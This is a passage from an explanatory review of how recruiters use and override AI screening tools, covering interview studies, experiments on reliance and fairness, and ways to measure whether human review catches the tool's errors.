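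The same director said his staff used an AI-written rubric without noticing that item seven did not belong in it, and the error led to inappropriate rankings. An interviewer who followed this rubric carefully would have repeated the mistake with every candidate. No override would have appeared in the records, because there was no recommendation for the interviewer to reject.

AI also selected evidence for hiring managers. One recruiter asked a chatbot to summarise each candidate's interview answers, then put the summary in the file for the hiring manager. Full transcripts were available, but people very rarely read them. If the summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, the manager has no obvious reason to open the transcript.

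Another recruiter used an agent that screened applicants and approved about 15% of them. She said she could move these people on to an interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible and the bot did what she told it to, but being responsible for a decision didn't mean she had examined it.

Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring. The phrase fits the rubric and the summaries well, but the AI's influence was not always harmful. One chief executive was reluctant to hire an applicant whom a colleague already knew. She changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who then did well on a take-home test. The tool may have corrected a person's prejudice in that case.

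### Orders to use AI

Many recruiters had limited choice about using these tools. One said that using AI to be more productive was a company goal for the following year, and that each person had to look for ways to use it more. Another said the company was asking for it. Pressure also came from colleagues who seemed to close vacancies faster, and from the belief that companies without AI would not survive.

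Pressure from above also exists outside recruitment. Tech Policy Press' *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* reports on interviews with 50 middle managers, which began in spring 2025. Executives expected them to keep up the appearance of a highly successful AI rollout. In a workplace like that, frequent overrides are awkward because they are evidence that the tool is making mistakes. A recruiter might keep quiet about them, much as some of the Italian and German professionals put company interests before their own view of fairness.

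However, an employer can require staff to use AI without requiring them to follow its recommendations. Surati and colleagues describe no employer that forbade overrides. An employer could require everyone to use a ranking tool and also to read a sample of low-scoring applications. The interviews suggest that employers are much more willing to set a goal for using AI than one for checking it.

### AI-written applications

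Recruiters also turned to AI because applicants were using it. They said AI made it easier for people to apply for jobs that didn't suit them, and one complained of salespeople applying to be content editors. More applications give recruiters more reason to filter automatically, which in turn gives applicants a reason to have AI rewrite their CVs to match the advert.

Matching tools reward CVs that closely fit the job description, but several recruiters had learned to distrust such CVs, which could lead them to override high scores more often. One treated bold type as a "yellow flag", and another spent time investigating whether applicants were real people. Some had fallen back on gut instinct and "vibe checks", and one admitted that this left plenty of room for bias. An applicant who paid a professional CV writer could lose out for the same reason as one who invented their experience.

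A polished application is a poor guide to an applicant's ability. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* argues that candidates' use of AI can make screening more or less accurate, depending on how the benefit varies with their expertise. If weaker candidates gain the most, applications become harder to tell apart. If experts gain the most, their applications stand out more, and a recruiter who rejects polished CVs will reject some of the best candidates.

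Targets can lead recruiters to edit candidates' CVs with AI, in which case a ranking tool would be scoring the recruiter's edits. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that others in the trade had done this to meet their numbers, and that the candidates then performed differently at interview than their CVs suggested.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer must be able to judge an application without the tool to recognise the tool's mistakes. Some recruiters had become reluctant to try. The chief executive compared reading a CV by hand to reading a book and said she wouldn't do it. A recruiter with a year's experience was trying to depend less on ChatGPT because she wanted to be able to do her job without it. Another used AI to write screening questions about technologies she didn't fully understand, and said she was "just reading from a prompter". She might not notice an answer that was plausible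 but wrong.

Some recruiters also gained skills from AI. The recruiter with the company-wide AI goal learned from ChatGPT how to write Excel formulas, and the one with the prompter used it to understand job descriptions well enough to talk to specialists. Whether recruiters lose skills by using AI probably depends on whether they use it to learn the work or to avoid it.

Nobody tested these recruiters' skills, and the interviewers asked them directly whether they had lost any. A recruiter who dislikes reading CVs may still read them well. The interviews are a reason to occasionally test how well recruiters assess applications without AI, but they don't prove that recruiters' judgement has declined.

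### How much 22 interviews can support

Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people on LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, then recruited three more through acquaintances and referrals. Participants described their work from memory, and three withheld details because of company policy. The researchers did not watch participants screen candidates, so the study cannot show how often an AI-written rubric or summary changed who was hired.

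The paper also relies heavily on a few talkative participants. Its claim that AI has led to higher staff turnover rests on a remark by the only recruiter it quotes on the subject. The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist and that recruiters can feel in control while they happen. They cannot show how common the practices are, even among US recruiters who use AI.

One recruiter said AI saved 60% of the working day, while another said that nobody's placement numbers had risen dramatically. None of the people quoted described using the saved time to review applications the tool had set aside. An employer that justifies a tool by saying it frees time for human judgement could easily check how recruiters use that time.

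### When an evaluator can see who follows the AI

Employers might try to discourage blind agreement by showing managers how often each reviewer follows the tool. The best evidence on this comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption*, in which Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers to sort blurred images into 16 categories. For each of 50 images, the freelancers gave their own answer, then saw the answer of an AI that was right 85% of the time and could switch to it. An HR specialist would later score them, and the score affected their chance of a second job at double the pay.

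All the workers knew that the specialist would see their accuracy. Two-thirds also knew that the specialist would see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when they and the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Visibility made workers less reliant on the AI and less accurate. Their first answers did not improve, and neither did their choices about when to switch to the AI's answer. Almog simulated workers in the hidden group refusing the same share of AI answers as the visible group, but at random, and accuracy fell by almost exactly as much. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track record made no difference.

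Workers had reason to fear being marked down for using AI. When Almog later asked returning workers to evaluate others, they marked people down for using it, even though their own pay depended only on how well they predicted accuracy. Three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's evaluation slightly more than one wrong answer did.

In hiring, a manager who watches agreement rates might similarly get more overrides without getting better ones. But watching them could also lead to fewer overrides. Almog's model predicts that people will follow AI too much if they expect a reward for it, and a recruiter whose company has an annual goal for AI use may well expect one. The AI in the experiment was also more accurate than any of the workers, which an employer can't assume of a ranking tool. And the workers answered before seeing its advice, whereas recruiters often see the score first.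 Being watched probably changes how recruiters use AI too, but the size and even the direction of the change may differ from those in the experiment.

Almog did not require anyone to explain a disagreement. In Kupfer and colleagues' earlier experiment, some participants expected to be asked for their reasons, but this had no significant effect on their checking or their choices. Neither experiment tested the arrangement most likely to discourage overrides, in which reviewers must write a justification only when they disagree with the tool.

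### Fear of getting it wrong

If a reviewer advances a low-scoring applicant and the hire fails, everyone can see who ignored the tool, but probably nobody will ever know if the reviewer accepts a wrong rejection. This gives a cautious reviewer a good reason to agree with low scores, whatever they think of the applicant.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) comes closest to testing such fears. In its experiment, 52 people diagnosed an invented disease in computer-generated creatures, with help from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was mild and stood to lose a £1.50 bonus. The other read that it was life-threatening and stood to lose £4.50.

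The people with more at stake took longer to decide, but were no more accurate and accepted more wrong advice. When their own first diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong, the median participant in this group kept the right answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the other group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may defer to the AI because they can't easily confirm their own judgement, or because deferring lets them share responsibility.

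Johnson's participants lost the same amount whether they made a mistake by following the AI or by overruling it, so the experiment didn't test the effect of blaming people only for overrides. Such blame would presumably push people further towards the tool. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that warning reviewers about serious consequences will make them more independent.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

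As of December 2026, no published study appears to have randomised management pressure on recruiters and tracked whom they hired. The evidence that this pressure affects hiring is therefore indirect.

An experiment that varies the pressure on recruiters looks feasible. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI or a choice between them. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and AI interviews increased job offers by 12%. The study did not vary the pressure on those recruiters.

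A similar firm could randomly give some recruiters 50 applications a day and others 200, or require some to give written reasons only for overrides and others for every decision. It would need to log which applications they opened and what they decided. It would also need to interview some applicants whom both the tool and the recruiter rejected. Without those interviews, it could count the overrides that pressure prevented but couldn't tell whether they would have been right.

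## Whether overrides lead to better or fairer hiring

An override improves hiring only if the reviewer knows something relevant that the score does not reflect. A reviewer who phones a nurse and confirms the missing registration has information the software lacked, but one who reads the same CV and simply rates it higher may have nothing to add. Even a reviewer with useful knowledge can act on it too often, and a simple model shows when that happens.

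### How much a second opinion is worth

Suppose that each applicant has a true quality, and that the tool's score and the reviewer's judgement both estimate it on the same scale. Both are right on average but miss by a random amount, and the size of one miss reveals nothing about the other. The most accurate way to combine them is a weighted average:

combined estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × judgement

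w = judgement's error variance ÷ (score's error variance + judgement's error variance)

The error variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical error. If the score is typically off by 1 point and the judgement by 2, the variances are 1 and 4, so the score gets a weight of 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8.

Suppose the tool scores Anna one point higher than Ben, but the reviewer prefers Ben. The combined estimate is higher for Ben only if 0.2 times the reviewer's gap is more than 0.8 times the tool's gap, so the reviewer has to score Ben more than four points higher than Anna. If the tool's gap is only a quarter of a point, a reviewer's gap of more than one point is enough, so overrides make most sense when the tool's scores are close.

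With the best weights, the typical miss falls from 1, the figure for the score alone, to 0.89. If the employer gives both opinions equal weight, it rises to 1.12. The best weights depend on which opinion is more accurate, so if the reviewer were more accurate by the same margin, the reviewer should overrule the tool unless the tool's gap was more than four times the reviewer's.

The benefit shrinks if the score and the judgement tend to be wrong about the same people:

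| Correlation between the errors | Best weight on the score | Gap in judgement needed to overrule a one-point score gap | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | More than 4 points | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | More than 7 points | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No gap is enough | 1 |

The tool and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes when the same thing misleads both, such as a CV with a missing job or a candidate who describes ordinary work in impressive terms. A reviewer who speaks to the applicant or checks a reference is more likely to make different mistakes.

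The model also assumes that neither opinion is consistently wrong about a group. If the tool is consistently wrong about one, correcting it would help more people than overriding individual scores.

### When the reviewer has already seen the score

The calculation assumes that the reviewer forms an opinion independently. Most reviewers see the score first, and their opinion then partly repeats it.

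Suppose a reviewer would have made the same judgement as before, but moves halfway towards the score after seeing it. This gives both opinions equal weight, so the typical miss is again 1.12. To do better than the tool alone, the reviewer would have to move more than 60% of the way towards the score, but not all the way. Few people could say how far a score has shifted their judgement, let alone control the shift that precisely.

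Seeing the score may also affect how carefully someone reads an application. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters spent less time on each application when they had a better tool. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, severely biased advice shaped most choices. If an employer treats agreement from a reviewer influenced by the score as a second opinion, it is partly counting the score twice.

Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the software's score. This would give the employer a more independent opinion, but someone would have to read each application properly.

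### Managers who hired against a test

The most direct evidence on real overrides predates today's AI products. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work.

The test covered technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and job scenarios. It graded 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers had the colour along with the CV and interview, and could hire whomever they preferred. The records from after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

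The main outcome was how long workers stayed. Among workers who had left, the median stay was only 99 days, and the firms had paid for several weeks of training. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, which let the researchers compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went unhired. They then divided by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool:

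exception rate = exceptions made ÷ most exceptions possible

If a manager hires two greens and two yellows from a pool of 10 green, 6 yellow and 4 red applicants, eight greens remain unhired. Each yellow was hired ahead of those eight greens, which makes 2 × 8 = 16 exceptions. The maximum is 4 × 16 = 64, which would occur if the manager hired all four reds ahead of the 16 greens and yellows. The exception rate is therefore 16/64, or 25%, close to the actual average of 22%.

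Among managers at the same location, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or about ten percentage points, hires' stays were 6% to 7% shorter. The 6% figure also adjusts for differences in the managers' applicant pools. The test also helped less at locations where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about a quarter at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

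Managers who overruled the test more often did not make better hires. They should have if they had overruled it only when they knew better, so Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many overrides came from bias or mistakes. Interviews gave these managers information the test lacked, but they seem to have given it too much weight.

The researchers also had some evidence that most employers lack about the applicants managers passed over, because some of these applicants got a job at the same location in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed roughly 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed roughly 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

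Managers might have accepted workers who would leave sooner because they worked faster. The researchers checked this using output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of hires, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

The study has important limits. Nobody randomly assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. But the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely. The test's supplier marketed it as a way to reduce staff turnover, so it probably performs best on length of stay. And the managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

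The results give employers with similar jobs good reason to look closely at managers who override often. But an average can hide a few people who override well, so the results don't show that having no overrides would be best. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports one study in which some judges outperformed algorithmic recommendations.

### When people and software judge the same candidates

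*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment at a large company that trained an algorithm to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews. The company then let the algorithm overrule experienced CV screeners on whom to interview in randomly chosen cases.

Candidates chosen only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than those chosen by both the algorithm and people. The interviewers did not know who had selected each candidate. When Cowgill used both assessments to predict the results, the algorithm's assessment received nearly all the weight, and he found no group of candidates whom people judged more accurately than the algorithm did.

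The algorithm did better because it weighed the information on the CV differently, not because it had more information. A recruiter who has read only the CV is in much the same position as these screeners, and the model gives that recruiter little reason to overrule a well-tested score.

Interviews should give human recruiters more of an advantage over AI. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) tested this with applicants for real jobs as programmers, web designers and content creators. A commercial AI tool scored 1,019 recorded interviews from transcripts alone. Four professional recruiters scored the same interviews on the same criteria, but could hear the applicants and, in some cases, see them. The recruiters didn't know an AI was also scoring the interviews.

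About a year later, the researchers found roughly 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn. The table shows how much the chance of each outcome changed, in percentage points, when one score was a standard deviation higher and the other stayed the same:

| Outcome | AI score | Recruiter's score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +6.8 | +0.9 |
| In work, among those unemployed when they applied | +8.8 | −2.0 |
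| Senior job title | +7.7 | −4.0 |

None of the recruiters' figures differed significantly from zero at the 5% level. On its own, a recruiter's score did predict whether someone found a new job, with a rise of 3.9 points. Most of this rise disappeared once the researchers included the AI score, so the recruiters had noticed something useful, but the AI score already reflected most of it. The margin of error still allows for a modest contribution from the recruiters of up to about five points.

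Neither score was a good predictor, and together they explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. LinkedIn also shows only who gets hired, not how well they work. The AI tool's supplier serves many large employers, so the same tool may have assessed some applicants when they applied elsewhere. If so, a high score could have predicted a new job partly because the tool helped them get it.

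Avery and colleagues examined why the recruiters did worse. Recruiters' scores for later answers closely followed their score for the first, with correlations above 0.80, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, in which a first impression influences later judgements. The pattern could also reflect something that stays the same throughout an interview, such as how clearly a person speaks. Recruiters' scores also became less predictive later in the day.

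If anchoring is the cause, an employer could have different recruiters score different answers, which might make human judgement more useful without giving it more weight. The experiment didn't test this, or any overrides, because the recruiters never saw the AI's scores. With only four recruiters, the results may also reflect those individuals as much as the profession.

### Whether people make the shortlist fairer

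Evidence is mixed on whether more accurate hiring is also fairer. In Cowgill's experiment, the algorithm was more accurate than the screeners and also led to more hires from groups they had tended to pass over, including women, racial minorities and people without a referral. Overriding its choices would have made hiring less accurate and less diverse.

Avery and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. They compared the top quarter of candidates according to the recruiters with the top quarter according to the AI:

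| | Everyone interviewed | Recruiters' top quarter | AI's top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 62.9% | 48.1% |
| Underrepresented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic | 32% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

The AI shortlisted more women and minority candidates, but its selection rates were less equal than the recruiters'. From these percentages, the recruiters selected women at about 0.85 times the rate of men. The AI selected women at about 1.55 times the rate of men, which means it selected men at about 0.64 times the rate of women. If recruiters had adjusted the AI's shortlist towards their own preferences, the rates would at first have become more equal and the number of women shortlisted would have fallen. Whether that would have been fairer depends on who could do the job best, which nobody measured directly.

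Recruiters at Jobindex, the Danish recruitment agency, shifted the results in favour of women. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* analyses 58,765 vacancies that the agency's recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. They searched a database of more than 180,000 CVs, rather than choosing among applicants, and contacted about 23 people per vacancy. The software recommended 100 people for each vacancy, but recruiters could skip this list.

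The table gives the selection-rate ratio for women against men, based on everyone whose CV was available:

| Who made the selection | Vacancies | Mean ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the recommendations first | 37,070 | 0.854 |

For each vacancy, the researchers counted the AI's top recommendations, up to the number of people the recruiter contacted. The result shows what would have happened if the software had contacted people by itself.

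Recruiters and AI together appeared fairer than either alone, but the difference between 0.854 and 0.813 is only 0.041, not the 0.063 given in the paper's text. The 0.063 figure matches the difference between recruiters who skipped the recommendations (0.813) and the searches other recruiters made after checking them (0.876).

Recruiters also chose when to check the recommendations, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked. For the vacancies they checked, the AI's own top recommendations already had a ratio of 0.710. The overall average of 0.699 implies a ratio of about 0.68 for the unchecked vacancies. That difference of roughly 0.03 existed before any recruiter intervened, so the type of vacancy could explain much of the 0.041.

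A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters checked the recommendations, the ratio was 0.710 for the AI's top choices and 0.791 for the people recruiters contacted from the recommended list. By choosing differently from the AI, recruiters closed more than a quarter of the gap to equal rates.

The recruiters did this without seeing names, photos or gender. The ratio was higher among people they contacted than among those whose profiles they only saw, so the researchers suggest that recruiters choose more fairly when they consider candidates more carefully. The researchers also suspect that the software learned biases from a time when recruiters could see names and photos. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation, so the result was probably not due to a few unusually fair-minded people.

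An overall ratio can hide large differences between occupations. Among people the recruiters contacted, the ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 for childcare, but 1.39 for executives and directors. Women had the higher rate in only 13 of 87 job categories. The overall ratio is also based on all available CVs, including those of people who couldn't do the job, so part of the gap may reflect differences in qualifications.

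Jobindex doesn't know whom its clients eventually hired. Vacancies with a higher ratio received very slightly more positive replies from candidates, so contacting more women didn't seem to reduce interest, but a positive reply doesn't mean the candidate was right for the job. Data on final hiring decisions is often missing. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which examines recommendations from the supplier pymetrics, also lacks data on how hiring managers used them.

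A fairer shortlist may not lead to fairer hiring if the manager and the tool rate candidates similarly. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) models a process in which an algorithm picks a shortlist and a manager hires from it. Requiring the algorithm to select groups at equal rates did not make the workforce more diverse when the algorithm's scores closely matched the manager's evaluations, because the manager then tends to rank the added candidates low for the same reasons the algorithm did. The quality of hires also fell as their ratings became more alike. Both results favour a tool that assesses qualities the manager doesn't.

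### Recommendations that allow for how people respond

People working with AI usually do worse than the better of the two would do alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reached this conclusion from 370 results in 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making decisions, as hiring does. Combinations did better where people alone outperformed the AI, perhaps because those people could tell when to take its advice.

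McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, argue that part of the problem is that developers usually train the tool to make the best decision by itself, as if nobody would ever overrule it. But a recommendation has no effect if the reviewer ignores it or would have made the same choice anyway, so a tool should concentrate on cases where reviewers tend to be wrong and are willing to take its advice.

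An online experiment with 1,083 people tested this, according to the November 2026 version of the paper. Each person decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants and could earn a $2 bonus if a randomly chosen decision was correct. Participants were told only which role each applicant wanted, while the software had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All participants could see a chart of how role and type together determined who was good. Using either fact alone perfectly would give 76% correct decisions.

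Every applicant for an engineering role was good, so participants didn't need advice about them. Three of the five type E applicants were good, so software working alone should recommend hiring all five. But two of the three good ones had applied for engineering roles, and a sensible participant would hire them anyway. Only one of the other three type E applicants was good, so advice to reject type E was more useful, provided that participants overruled it for engineers.

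The researchers compared four designs with no advice at all:

| Design | Advises hiring | Advises rejecting | Gives no advice | Correct decisions by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | – | All types | 69.5% |
| Predictive: best decision by itself | B, C, D, E | A | – | 76.2% |
| Complementary: ignores engineers | B, C, D | A, E | – | 81.6% |
| Triage: leaves some cases to people | D, E | A | B, C | 78.8% |
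| Complementary triage: does both | D | A, E | B, C | 80.1% |

On its own, the complementary design would have been right only 72% of the time, compared with 76% for the predictive one. When people made the final decision, the complementary design did more than five points better than the predictive one. An employer that tested only the software would have chosen the predictive design.

People also overruled the complementary advice more often than the predictive advice (25.6% of cases versus 19.7%). Here more overrides went with better decisions, the opposite of what Hoffman and colleagues found. The participants had a fact the software lacked and knew exactly when it mattered. An override rate doesn't show whether managers have this kind of knowledge or are overruling a good test on a hunch.

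A perfectly rational participant using the complementary triage design would have been correct 96% of the time, but actual participants managed only 80.1%, no better than with the simpler complementary design. Many didn't fully understand the tool, and 376 of the 961 people who received advice got at least one question about it wrong. The benefits of the better designs were clearer among those who answered every question correctly, so an employer may do better with advice its reviewers understand than with advice that is best in theory.

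Real recruiters have no chart showing which combinations of facts make a good employee, and interviews rarely settle the question as clearly as "engineering" did in the experiment. The experiment also measured only accuracy, not fairness. A tool that leaves certain cases to reviewers does nothing to correct the reviewers' prejudices in those cases.

Finding out where reviewers go wrong is also difficult. All type D applicants were good, but participants without advice rejected about a third of them, so advice to hire type D could only help. The researchers knew this because they had invented the applicants. An employer doesn't learn how good its rejected applicants were, and McLaughlin and Spiess recognise that this makes it harder to build such a tool from ordinary records.

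One of their solutions is for an employer to randomly assign applicants to one of two recommendation rules, then compare the total value of the people hired under each, after subtracting the cost of hiring them. The employer wouldn't need to know how the rejected applicants would have performed, but it would need many hires and a reasonable measure of performance. It could also record selection rates for each demographic group, because the rule that produces the best hires may not be the fairest.

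## How to measure whether human review works

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the tool's recommendations that reviewers change. A very low rate isn't reliable evidence of rubber-stamping, nor is a higher one reliable evidence of care, because two reviewers can have the same rate even if one corrects many of the tool's mistakes and the other does more harm than good.

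### What the override rate leaves out

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Two reviewers each go through all of them and override 50.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 45 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Correct recommendations reversed | 5 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Detection rate | 45% | 5% |
| False-override rate | 0.6% | 5% |
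| Wrong decisions after review | 60 | 140 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer corrects, and the false-override rate is the share of correct recommendations that a reviewer reverses. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Reviewer A's overrides reduce the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 60, while reviewer B's increase it to 140. B overrides 50 recommendations, of which only five are wrong, and someone who picked 50 at random would do as well on average.

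Published figures can be just as ambiguous. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Reviewers A and B follow their tool at the same rate. A low override rate may not even reflect reviewers' own choices. The same paper describes an algorithm that Poland's employment service used to sort job seekers until 2019, where some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

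*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong and intervenes once there is enough evidence. Signal detection theory has a standard measure of how well someone tells right from wrong cases:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A's d′ is about 2.4 and B's is 0. Under the theory's usual assumptions, a reviewer as discerning as A but more willing to override might correct 78 errors and reverse 45 correct recommendations. That reviewer would end up with 67 wrong decisions, slightly more than A, but would miss only 22 of the tool's errors instead of 55. An employer that worries most about wrongly rejecting people might prefer this reviewer to A.

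*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo et al., 2024) similarly distinguishes following advice too often or too rarely from being unable to tell good advice from bad. The distinction matters because B needs better information or training, and telling B to override more often would only produce more random overrides.

### Recording a judgement before the advice

In *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures of appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow advice when it is right and resist it when it is wrong:

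relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Someone who scored 0.3 on the first and 0.7 on the second would ignore most of the correct advice that would have fixed their mistakes, but resist most of the wrong advice that contradicted their own judgment.

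Neither measure works unless people record a judgement before they see the advice. Suppose a tool gives a qualified nurse a low score and the reviewer rejects her. The score may have changed the reviewer's mind, or the reviewer may have made the same mistake without it. We can't tell which happened from the final decision alone.

In an invented example, a reviewer judges 200 applications before and after seeing the tool's scores, and the tool is wrong about 20 of them. Among the 180 that the tool gets right, the reviewer first misjudges 45 and then corrects 27 of those, so relative AI reliance is 27/45, or 0.6. Among the 20 that the tool gets wrong, the reviewer is right at first about 12 and keeps the right judgment on 6, so relative self-reliance is 6/12, or 0.5. The other eight tool errors count towards neither measure, because the reviewer made the same mistake before seeing the scores.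 If the reviewer never corrects those eight, the detection rate is only 6 out of 20, or 30%.

The example also shows how quickly the sample shrinks. A result of 6 out of 12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, people answered before seeing the AI's advice. Eight experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched their answer, but neither figure shows whether the advice was right. Twenty of the experiments used lay participants or crowdworkers, so there is little basis for saying what a normal score would be for a professional recruiter.

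Answering first also changes the task. Reviewers may defend an answer they have already given. They have also at least read the application, which someone working down a ranked list may not have done. Their results could therefore be better than their everyday work.

An employer can avoid this by hiding the score on a random share of applications and comparing the decisions with and without it. Gaudeul and colleagues did something similar by giving one group of professionals no tool. This design shows how much a tool shifts decisions on average, but not which decisions it changes.

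### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to assess oversight. The first is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm, for example, that reviewers have had training and that the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but an employer could tick every box and still have a reviewer like B. The second is to watch reviewers at work and measure whether they find errors and override them accurately. That takes research expertise, the results may not apply in another setting, and it is unclear whether to repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by testing where a checklist gives no clear answer.

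Paperwork can reveal some problems with human review, but it can't show how many errors a reviewer would catch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes a template for documenting who oversees a system and how, and applies it to a hiring case. The completed template identified two people formally responsible for oversight, and a risk that neither would take responsibility.

Four tests can provide more direct evidence. The time estimates below assume that reading an application takes three minutes and preparing a planted one takes 15 minutes.

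| Test | Rough cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 80 planted applications, half with wrong scores | 20 hours to prepare, 4 hours to review | Which known errors reviewers miss |
| Blind second review of 99 rejections | 5 hours for each reader | Wrong rejections, including kinds nobody expected |
| Time and pages opened | Very little if the software records them | Applications nobody read |
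| Selection-rate ratios before and after review | Little time, but requires demographic data | Whether review widens or narrows gaps between groups |

### Planting known errors

Airports already test security staff this way. Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model, inserts fake threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one.

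To do the same in hiring, an employer lists the errors it cares about, such as a missed professional registration or a top grade for someone without a required licence. It takes 80 old applications, changes the identifying details and attaches wrong scores to 40 of them. The other 40 get correct scores, so that the employer can also measure how often reviewers override correct scores. The employer spreads the applications over several vacancies and withdraws them before anyone sends interview invitations, so that no real applicant loses a place.

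For each missed error, the employer should check whether the reviewer never opened the application, opened it without noticing the problem, or noticed and did nothing. A reviewer who never opens low-scoring applications needs more time or a different screen, while one who notices errors but doesn't correct them may be afraid to override the tool.

If a reviewer catches 18 of the 40 errors, the detection rate is 45%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 60%. This estimate is precise enough to tell A from B, but not to rank two reviewers who score 45% and 55%.

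*Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from the ICO, the UK regulator, suggests a variation: "mystery shopping" exercises, in which reviewers who disagree with the AI receive deliberately misleading information. This could show whether a reviewer abandons a sound judgement under pressure.

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted applications, especially if they name employers that don't exist, share a writing style or all arrive on the same day. A reviewer could then get a perfect result on the test while skimming the real applications. Changing the score on a real old application leaves fewer clues than inventing a CV. The employer can also mix planted and real applications and ask a few colleagues to pick out the planted ones. If they do better than chance, the planted applications need to be more realistic. The employer can also compare reading times. A reviewer who spends three minutes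 on planted applications and 20 seconds on real ones has probably spotted the difference.

Testing reviewers with planted errors may overstate their everyday performance, even when the test is well disguised. The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when errors are rare, and errors are more common during the test than in everyday work. The test also covers only errors that somebody thought to plant.

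### A blind second look at rejections

A second review of real rejections can reveal errors that tests with planted errors don't cover. The employer draws a random sample from everyone it rejected, including people who failed knock-out questions and those whose CVs the software couldn't read. It removes the score, the rank and the first reviewer's decision, and mixes in some applications that advanced so the second reviewer can't assume that everyone was rejected. The second reviewer then judges each original CV against the written criteria. The EDPS describes a stricter version in which two people assess each case without seeing each other's decisions.

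If 3% of rejections are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is 1 − 0.97ⁿ. For this to reach 95%,

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.97) ≈ 98.4

so the employer has to sample 99 applications. The number rises quickly as errors become rarer:

| Share of rejections that are wrong | Sample for a 95% chance of including one | Reading time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.5 hours |
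| 5% | 59 | 3 hours |
| 3% | 99 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |

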